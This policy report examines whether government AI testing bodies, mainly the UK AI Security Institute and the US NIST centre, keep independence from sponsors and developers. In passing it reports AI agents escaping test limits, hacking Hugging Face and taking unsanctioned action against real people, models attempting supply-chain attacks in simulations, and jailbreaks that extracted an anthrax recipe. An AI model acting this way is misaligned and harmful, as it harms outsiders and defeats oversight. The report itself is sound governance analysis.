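# Whether government-convened AI advisory panels keep the independence to criticise the developers they assess

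## What independence means for a panel that a government appoints

Governments seldom employ enough people who understand advanced AI, so they appoint outsiders or open new offices to advise them on the technology and test it. In this report, a convened panel is any body whose members or staff a government appoints to advise on AI or assess it. Its sponsor is the government or international organisation that funds, appoints and houses it. The developers are the companies that build the AI models it assesses, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers know far more about their own models than outsiders do. A convened panel is one of the few places where the public might get a second opinion, but that opinion is of little use if the panel can publish it only when it is favourable.

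Convened panels take several forms. An advisory committee, whose members mostly serve part-time and have other jobs, meets occasionally and sends recommendations to a minister or an agency. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act, *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (2022), covers nearly any committee, panel or task force that the President or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice, except those made up wholly of federal employees. A state testing institute has salaried staff who run experiments on AI models. Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and Singapore had all opened one by 2024. That year, *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, listed their main tasks as evaluating AI systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. A scientific panel reviews published research and reports what is known, but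 normally does no testing itself. A standards committee writes technical rules within a standards organisation, often at a government's request. Companies commonly send the engineers who sit on it, so of these forms it fits the term "convened panel" least well.

A union seat is a place on one of these panels that a government reserves for a trade union, and its holder has a different duty from the other members. In 2004 GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, distinguished between two kinds of member. "Representatives" reflect the views of the group that sent them and go through no conflict-of-interest review, while "special government employees" advise on the government's behalf and do go through one. GAO found at least three agencies that appointed most or all of their members as representatives even when they wanted advice on the government's behalf, so those members skipped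 the review. A union delegate is supposed to argue for workers, but an academic is not supposed to argue quietly for a company, and appointing the academic as a representative makes that harder to catch.

Unlike all of these, a regulator has legal power to demand information and to punish. The European Union's AI Office has testing duties like those of the national institutes, but it can also require information from developers and impose sanctions. A watchdog is a non-governmental organisation that investigates developers or governments without official appointment.

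### Independence from the sponsor and independence from the developer

An independent panel may be one that the government appointing it cannot steer, or one that the companies it assesses cannot steer. The US statute on advisory committees covers both, requiring legislation that creates a committee to guard against advice "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". On an AI committee, the appointing authority is the government sponsor, and a developer is clearly a special interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, also calls for auditors free from "commercial or political influence".

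A project can be independent of government but not of AI developers, or the reverse. No government convened FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. But OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), and the mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The opposite case is a testing office that is publicly funded, so no developer pays its salaries, but whose head the government can replace at will.

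The two kinds of dependence can also combine. When the Associated Press revealed in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) that the American testing centre's staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House, critics worried that officials might mute the centre's findings in deference to the tech industry. In that situation a developer needs influence only over the sponsor, which can then instruct the panel to do what the developer wants. This is hard to see from outside, and a panel with no industry money or members can still end up protecting industry.

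### Five channels of dependence

State audit offices, which check a government's own accounts, faced this problem long before AI. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence*, from their international federation, INTOSAI, lists conditions for independence that include security of tenure, unrestricted access to information, and freedom over the content and timing of reports. The summary in *8 Pillars of Independence*, from their Pacific association, PASAI, also lists financial and managerial autonomy. When these conditions are not met, most of the channels through which somebody else can soften what a panel publishes are open. Those channels are funding, the selection of members, briefing and access, control over publication, and tenure.

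Funding limits a panel's independence mostly because the panel anticipates how its funder will react. If the budget comes up every year, the director can guess which topics will make the next negotiation harder and choose others, without anyone making a threat. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on monitoring for AI systems that slip out of human control, warns that direct government money can bring a national-security slant. It also accepts free computing power and model access from developers as necessary in practice, provided that written agreements keep the developers from shaping priorities or publication.

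There is a bad precedent for letting developers pay their evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares today's private AI evaluators with the credit rating agencies before 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency went to another. Public funding removes a panel's incentive to please developers, but makes it depend on its sponsor's annual budget round. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) sketches an independent body to judge developers' answers about who controls their systems. As a partial remedy for this dependence, the body would have two years of funding in hand before it published its first judgement.

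A government can influence a panel without instructing its members, by appointing people who already agree with it. US law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent, but leaves open who judges the balance. Independence from developers is hard to secure because few people can do the work. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff, and cite research that found shared professional and social networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk. A declaration of interests, in which members list jobs, shares, grants and other ties that could sway their judgement, will reveal shareholdings, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit. No form will reveal a shared outlook or an old friendship. It is not clear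 that panels should screen out such ties, since a panel without anyone who had ever worked near a developer might not understand the models.

A panel's independence also depends on what it gets to see. In the US, the agency official assigned to an advisory committee must call or approve each meeting and attend it, and may adjourn it whenever he or she judges that to be in the public interest. The official also approves the agenda, except on committees that advise the President. The same statute opens most meetings and papers to the public, so outsiders can at least see how the official steers the committee. Developers control access to their models. Testing institutes want pre-release access, which lets them test a model before the public can use it. In most countries this access is voluntary, so developers grant it by agreement and may withdraw it because no law requires it. Sending questions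 to a model through the company's interface reveals much less than examining its internals, or testing it before the company has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Kalkar and colleagues collect reports of developers who withheld details of models and gave outside evaluators very little time. Evaluators in that position can write only hedged reports, and those who hope to see the next model also have a reason to keep the tone friendly.

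A sponsor that controls publication can edit or classify a report, but often it only needs to delay it, since a fault disclosed six months after a model's release may concern a product that the developer has already replaced. This control is hard to police because the reasons for holding back are often good. Test results can contain trade secrets, or instructions that would help an attacker. The sketch in *Who Can Say No?* bars any funder from seeing a judgement before publication, unless the funder is the organisation under judgement. Kalkar and colleagues would let the developer answer the findings but would keep unresolved disputes in the record. They would also make "insufficient evidence" a valid published result, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding evidence.

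Tenure covers dismissal, non-renewal and abolition. Dismissal makes news, but non-renewal rarely does, and US law makes it the default, because a committee that the President or an agency creates lapses after two years unless they renew it. Congress sensibly wanted to clear away committees that had outlived their purpose, but the rule also lets a sponsor get rid of an irritating committee by doing nothing. Members who want a second term can work this out during their first. The independence test in *Who Can Say No?*, "Who can remove a member, and who pays them", covers two of the five channels. Developers rarely control the tenure of a convened panel directly, but they do control that of private evaluators, whom they can stop using.

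Closeness to government may make a panel more effective. Some observers told the Associated Press that bringing the American centre nearer to the President could win it prominence and perhaps money, and a panel that those in power ignore may protect nobody. A private warning that leads a developer to fix a fault before release arguably does more good than a public one afterwards. But outsiders cannot tell whether a panel is giving effective private warnings or none at all.

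### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which a body meant to oversee an industry comes to serve it. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whose definition *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites, included any process through which special interests affect state intervention. Sidney Shapiro's narrower definition requires agencies to consistently adopt the policies that the companies they regulate prefer. Successful lobbying over one clause is therefore capture only under Dal Bó's definition. *Law Proofing the Future* also gives the usual reasons why AI is prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, the companies know more than the officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

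*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and 9 the management of information. Agenda-setting matters most for convened panels, because a panel that never takes up a question produces no findings to suppress. These are experts' impressions, and the interviews could not show how often each method succeeds.

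*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Trinity College Dublin, sorts the tactics of regulatory capture into 27 mechanisms under five headings: direct influence on policy, such as lobbying; conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in companies they oversee; market influence; elusion of law; and influence over knowledge and public debate. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to develop the scheme. The team then applied it to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from their own collection and sampled 75 Reuters stories from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

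Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, overlapped in part on 44 and had nothing in common on 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. That left 249 instances, 79 in the researchers' own 25 articles and 170 in the Reuters set. Eleven articles, all from Reuters, contained no capture.

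The 249 is best read as a count of tactics that journalists reported. The 27 mechanisms include hyping a technology and complaining in public about unfair rules, which do not prove that anyone has captured a regulator. The results also depend heavily on the choice of articles, since lobbying turned up in 40% of the researchers' own set and 3% of the Reuters stories. With so little agreement in the first round, another pair of coders might well have reached a different total. Birhane and colleagues say that they measured neither the extent of capture nor its effect on regulation. Their list of mechanisms is more useful than their totals, because one can look for several of them in a panel's records. The articles contained ten high-profile cases of people moving between government and industry, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official still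 held a stake in a company while in office.

A panel can also withhold criticism for reasons other than capture. A minister who has bought a faulty system for the benefits office, or who wants a developer to build a data centre in a marginal constituency, has their own reasons to dislike a critical report, even if no company asks them for anything.

### What the evidence can show

An adverse finding is a published finding that names a developer or its model and reports a failing. It shows that criticism was possible once, on that subject and under that sponsor. It is weaker evidence of independence when the sponsor already dislikes the company, as with a rival country's developer, because publishing it took no independence from the sponsor. Dissent is a published statement in which members of a panel disagree with its report or its sponsor. It is usually more informative because it gives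 reasons.

Resignations often come without a stated reason. The head of the American testing centre left in July 2026 after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, could report no reason for the departure. The headline would be the same whether the head left over a dispute about findings or for a better job.

Silence is the commonest evidence and the hardest to read. An example with invented numbers gives an idea of how much it is worth. Suppose a serious fault turns up in 30% of assessments. An independent body publishes 90% of the faults it finds and a dependent body publishes 30%. In any one assessment the chance of no adverse finding is then

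1 − 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.73 for the independent body, and
1 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.91 for the dependent one.

The probability of five assessments with no adverse finding is 0.73⁵ = 0.21 for an independent panel and 0.91⁵ = 0.62 for a dependent one, so this record is about three times as likely from a dependent panel. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance of dependence at about 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the panel is independent and had nothing bad to publish. An adverse finding is three times as likely from an independent panel (0.27 per assessment, against 0.09), so one such finding offsets about five assessments without any.

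The result is sensitive to the fault rate. If developers offer only their safer models for testing, and faults turn up in 10% of assessments instead of 30%, five assessments without an adverse finding favour dependence by only about 1.4 to 1. The calculation also assumes that outsiders know how many assessments took place, and often they don't. In Britain, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to give pre-release access. A year without an adverse finding might therefore cover five assessments or none, and if it covers none, it is not evidence of dependence on the sponsor.

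## The UK AI Security Institute and Britain's dissolved advisory boards

The AI Security Institute is the British body that asks developers for pre-release access. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no separate legal existence. Parliament never passed an act to create it. Ministers set its remit and budget, and a minister answers for it in the House of Commons.

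The idea for the AI Safety Institute came out of a meeting in Downing Street in 2023 between the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled them telling him that the pace of progress surprised even them, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. That year his government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and in November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, turned it into the permanent institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified this partly on the grounds that only governments can test for national-security dangers, because the tests need very sensitive knowledge. So the heads of the companies whose models the institute tests had helped persuade the government that it needed to understand those models better.

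### Money, staff and remit

The institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. At that rate the money would last a little over three and a half years, longer than most public bodies can count on. The American equivalent gets about $10 million a year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced another £500 million from the Budget for purposes including frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but gave no separate figure for the institute.

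None of this money comes from developers, and a budget of this size makes the institute less likely to soften a finding to survive the next spending round. The money may instead tempt the institute to overstate risks. Ministers have increased its funding as they have become more worried about AI, so its managers have some reason to keep them worried.

The institute has a little over 100 staff, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Mint's columnist names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among their former employers. Nobody below the senior leadership earns more than £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some of them call a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that they expect to return to industry. Someone who may apply to Anthropic in two years has a mild reason to stay on good terms with it, and a declaration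 of interests would not show this because no job has been offered yet.

The government has openly used its control over the institute's remit. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The same press release announced an agreement on using AI to grow the economy with Anthropic, a developer the institute tests.

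The sponsor clearly set the agenda here, but the practical loss looks small. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. The AI Security Institute's blog lists no posts devoted to bias, even from before the renaming. Afterwards the institute still studied whether chatbots misinform voters and how well they persuade people on politics, neither of which is an obvious subject for a security agency. However, there is no record of the studies that staff would have proposed under the old remit and now never will.

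Testing and policy overlap at the top of the institute. Jade Leung had become its chief technology officer by May 2024, and in May 2026 she held that post while also advising the Prime Minister, then Keir Starmer, on AI. The double role meant she could take test results directly to the Prime Minister, who could act on them. It also meant that someone who helped shape the government's overall approach to AI, which includes good relations with the developers, helped decide what to test and publish. Adam Beaumont, the interim director at the time, had been the top AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, held his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and attended Cabinet.

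### Personal ties to the developers

The Citizens, a British non-profit organisation, investigated the Frontier AI Taskforce for conflicts of interest in 2023. The clearest conflict on record is Hogarth's early investment in Anthropic. After taking the job, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its prospective valuation was $900 billion. Keeping the stake could have multiplied his money by as much as 200, before dilution by later investors.

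Selling the shares resolved the financial conflict about as fully as anyone could, and it cost him far more than declaring them would have. That cost also shows how strongly the shares could have influenced him had he kept them. But he sold them after he joined, so for a while the chairman owned part of a company that the body was preparing to test.

The more recent cases concern people who had left the government. Sunak, who founded the institute, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs agreed in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Dame Chi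 Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what assessment officials had made before letting him keep both posts, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

The two men's new jobs may give Anthropic a hearing with the ministers who decide the institute's remit, its powers and whether it will ever be backed by legislation, but neither job gives the company control over the institute's tests.

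The institute's employees can say little publicly because they work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Mint's columnist reports that in private they voice concerns about the safety of new models, and that many want more government intervention. As a result, in September 2026 Anthropic's staff were more outspoken in public than the civil servants who test its models. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and that Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

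### How voluntary access works

The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. At Bletchley in 2023 the leading companies accepted that governments would test their models, and early in 2024 the institute ran its first tests on a frontier model before deployment. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. Neither side can normally enforce a memorandum of understanding in court, so the parties' behaviour is a better guide to the institute's position than the text of their agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company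 share a model, and that only legislation would change that.

Developers then give the institute varying amounts of access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Anthropic let government researchers in 2025 work with models at several stages of development, with configurations that the public never saw, and with data on its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Developers do not tell the institute how they trained the models.

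Some teams test a model's safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to get round its refusals. In a session that the New York Times watched, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it supplied a recipe. Other teams measure what a model can do without safeguards, such as whether it can carry out a 32-step attack on a company network that takes a skilled human about 20 hours.

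The institute's results go to the developer first. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, which plays the attacker, described the next step: "They try to fix it, report something back to us." Anthropic changed its defences in response to the institute's findings. The institute probably does the most good at this stage, which is also when the developer has the most say, since it decides what to fix and whether to delay the release.

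The institute posts results on its website and publishes a longer report on trends, but it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same pre-release access as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

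Ministers have not kept to that rule. In September 2026, when newspapers were asking about a model that Anthropic had withheld, the Cabinet Office volunteered that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as a model under evaluation. Both disclosures helped the government answer a story about lost access. If ministers name tests when they want to reassure the public but decline requests for a full list, the public will hear when the institute gets access but seldom when it doesn't.

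The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also changed the emphasis of the AI Security Institute's results, though not the numbers, when it presented the institute's trends report of December 2025. The report said that the institute had found weaknesses in every system it tested, that safeguards varied between models, and that one model had taken 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The department's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) described this comparison of two models as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" and announced that "huge strides are being made". It did repeat the finding that every system remained open to some form of bypass, and it noted that the report was not intended to make policy recommendations.

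### Findings that name a model

In its first published results, in May 2024, the institute reported that even basic jailbreaks defeated the safeguards of the leading models it had tested, but it did not say whose models they were. It started naming them that November. The table gives the main steps since then, based on the institute's own summaries unless the text below says otherwise.

| Date | Model or developer | Headline result | Adverse finding? |
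| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | None named | Basic jailbreaks defeat the safeguards | No, because nobody is named |
| Nov and Dec 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet; OpenAI's o1 | Joint pre-release evaluations with the US institute | Mainly measurements |
| Dec 2025 | All systems tested | Weaknesses in every one | Applies to everyone at once |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Marked improvement in multi-step cyber-attacks | Capability, not a failing |
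| Spring 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Second model to finish a simulated attack from start to end | Capability, not a failing |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | AI agents acted without permission against real people and organisations | Yes |
| 28 Sept 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | More unsanctioned attacks in simulation than earlier OpenAI models | Yes |

For most of the period, then, the institute named models when it was measuring ability. Developers can easily live with such findings. Even an alarming one, such as that a model is the best yet at breaking into networks, is also a kind of advertisement, and Anthropic had itself announced that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The institute tended to leave out names when it reported failed safeguards, which do embarrass a company. One exception came in May 2026, when The New York Times reported that the red team had broken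 through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In the same article, the newspaper withheld the name of the chatbot that gave out the anthrax recipe, for safety reasons.

The example in the previous section used invented numbers, with serious faults in 30% of assessments. For safeguards the rate seems to be close to 100%, since the institute found weaknesses in every system. If an independent body published 90% of these faults and a dependent body 30%, as in that example, the dependent body would be seven times as likely to publish no adverse finding about a tested model's safeguards (0.70 against 0.10). Such silence is probably weaker evidence of dependence than this ratio suggests, because even a fully independent tester would hesitate to publish an unrepaired weakness in a system that millions of people use. When every model has such weaknesses, naming one would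 also unfairly suggest that its rivals are safe. A better test would be whether the institute names the model once the developer has had time to fix the fault, or has refused to.

The two findings of August and September 2026 differ from the earlier ones because they concern what the models did unasked. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches targets by tampering with software they rely on. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The technology site TNW gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6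 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

These findings are adverse, and each names a product of a company whose goodwill the institute depends on. The institute needed OpenAI's help to test Astra, because an outsider cannot switch off a company's classifiers, so OpenAI helped produce a result that reflected badly on it. The August report also embarrassed the institute, and therefore the government, because the institute's own test had let agents reach outsiders. In October the institute followed up with an account of the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

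Two things reduce their value as evidence of independence. When agents have acted against real people and organisations, those affected may find out anyway, so silence would have been risky. The developers were also admitting to similar failures by then. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and OpenAI wanted to report such incidents to the US government. A tester risks less by publishing a fault when the developer has just admitted a worse one. The institute was willing to criticise two of its most important partners by name within two months, but it did so when conditions for such criticism were the most favourable they had been.

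The institute's findings on Chinese models add little evidence about its independence. In July the institute and its American counterpart reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models on cyber tasks, and the institute separately compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models. Anybody can download and test the three Chinese models because they are open-weight, so the institute did not need the developers' permission and did not risk losing future access.

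### Seventeen days without access

In 2026 the pressure on voluntary access came from the government of the developers' home country, although most discussions assume that if such access fails, it will be because the developer withdrew it.

A warning came in June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted the order less than three weeks later. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given the British institute the model to test before release, though comparable American organisations had it. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the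 first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason. That month it gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British officials' fear that American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration and that only Washington would review frontier AI. Asked about the report in the Commons on 9 September, the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, replied that AI posed risks to national security and might also help to solve them, which did not address the question. The institute was more direct. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, it wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. The institute had publicly named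 a developer that had not given it a model. Its statement was factual and made no complaint, but it came from officials while the Prime Minister was avoiding the subject.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Britain would have its access back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who link to both stories, say the interruption lasted 17 days. That is the gap between the two articles, so the request may have been made before 24 September. The Telegraph's report came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1.

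It is also uncertain what Britain regained. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost anything beyond the one model. When Narayan announced in October that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models", he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the White House's reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He acknowledged that a country relying on technology from abroad has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any such arrangement will last.

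If the institute loses pre-release access to a model, it can still criticise the model, because it can usually test it after release. But it loses the chance to test while the developer can still change the safeguards before launch. The institute could not test Mythos 5.1 even after release, because Anthropic restricted the model to selected American organisations. The more dangerous a model is, the more likely its developer is to release it only to a few organisations, which leaves excluded testers unable to test it even after launch.

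The institute published its critical results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's story, when it had strong reasons to avoid annoying OpenAI or Washington. An institute afraid of losing access might well have delayed them. However, officials may have set the date weeks earlier, and withholding the results would have looked bad later because OpenAI had already begun to release the model. Even so, this is the best single piece of evidence that the institute publishes criticism despite outside pressure.

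It says less about pressure from the institute's own sponsor. Britain could end the reliance on goodwill by making access compulsory, at least for models sold in the country. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models, and in August 2026 Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* was still calling on the government to deliver it. In September, Onwurah wrote to ask Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. The institute's dependence on developers is therefore partly its sponsor's choice, which a body inside a ministry is badly placed to criticise.

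Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, propose another way to reduce the institute's dependence on developers, which is to give it more work that needs no privileged access. It could help build a British industry of private AI evaluators, for which a government roadmap foresees nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and lead research on neglected problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. They argue that the institute could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. But it would face a new conflict of interest if it helped the industry grow while setting the requirements for its work, although they would leave the certifying of firms to a separate accreditation body.

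### The letter of 29 November

The institute's strongest public statement about the industry was a letter to the Prime Minister from its directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. They wrote the four-page letter on a Sunday, and Downing Street published it on the Monday, the day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee of Commons select committee chairs and read part of it aloud.

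They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that these will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, summarising Politico, adds that signs of that process might appear only after it had begun, and that several authorities and AI companies warned the technology might already be crossing safety thresholds.

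This is blunt for civil servants. It contradicts the developers' assurance that they can manage what they are building, and the earlier ministerial claim of huge strides. But the quoted passages criticise the whole industry, and the warning about thresholds draws on the companies' own concessions. None of them names a developer that has done worse than the others, or faults a minister for leaving the institute without legal powers.

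The circumstances suggest that Downing Street wanted the letter. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, and the directors' letter is dated Sunday. On the Monday he asked the institute to publish it and used it to launch a plan for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. His request for publication shows only that the contents suited the government. But according to the Financial Times, AI had seemed a largely peripheral matter to Burnham when he took office in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd, cited in The Week's round-up *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), thought it took the letter and a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get him "truly exercised". If so, the directors told him something he had not been keen to hear.

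Burnham's response included a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a call for independent experts to check that developers are managing the risks. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. The legislation in the same release was a cyber-security bill covering essential services, data centres and IT providers, so developers could still decline testing.

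Parliament has found the institute less forthcoming than Downing Street has. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet it for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The institute did not confirm the request for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told de Zoete, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute may have been slow because it was overloaded. But select committees are one of the few places where officials can face questions that their minister did not choose.

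### The board that ended in 2023 and the panel of 2026

Britain once had a more formally independent source of advice. In 2018 the government founded the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise it on the use of data and AI, and gave it an advisory board of outsiders. Ministers appointed the board through the public appointments process, in which a department advertises the post, a panel interviews candidates and the minister chooses from those the panel judges suitable. An independent commissioner oversees the rules for these appointments. Unlike the institute's leaders, who are officials within a department, the board's members were public figures with careers elsewhere, who could lose the post without losing their livelihood.

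The board had no laboratory and no access to unreleased models. Its strength was public argument, much of it about the state. In 2020 the centre's review of bias in algorithmic decision-making recommended that public bodies be required to disclose the algorithms they use in significant decisions about people. The members' terms ended in September 2023 and the government appointed no successors. The centre continued inside the department, and within two months Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley.

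The rules safeguarded how board members were appointed but did not protect the board from closure, so ministers could end it by leaving the seats empty. Closing the institute would mean finding new work for more than 100 specialists and explaining the decision to foreign governments that have copied the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. The institute's size therefore gives it some of the security it lacks in law, though a minister could still replace its director or narrow its remit again.

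In 2026 the government created a Responsible AI Advisory Panel to advise on the government's own use of AI. This remit covers part of the old board's subject but not developers' decisions about what to build and release. If the panel criticises anyone, it will usually be a department. It could also criticise a developer as a supplier, for example when a ministry buys the developer's chatbot to answer questions about benefits, but it would then be criticising a product that its own sponsor had chosen and paid for.

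## The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre

The US body that tests AI models has had three names in three years, but it has always been a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department best known for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. According to NIST, Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. No statute sets out its duties, so a Commerce Secretary can rename it or rewrite its mission without asking Congress.

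When the department first renamed the centre, it criticised the previous government, claiming that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The second renaming was mostly a change of vocabulary. Trump had told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, according to the government-technology site MeriTalk.

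NIST sets out the centre's mission under its third name on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is to assess the capabilities of both American and "adversary" systems, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it is to look for backdoors and malign influence only in the adversaries' systems. It is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so it also has the job of defending abroad the American developers it assesses.

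### Two figures for one budget

Congress appropriates $10 million a year for the centre. A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, is spread over two years and adds $5 million in 2026. This is why the Associated Press reports a budget of $10 million a year, while *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, gives a figure of about $15 million for 2026. One article puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British institute's and the other at about a sixth, but both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

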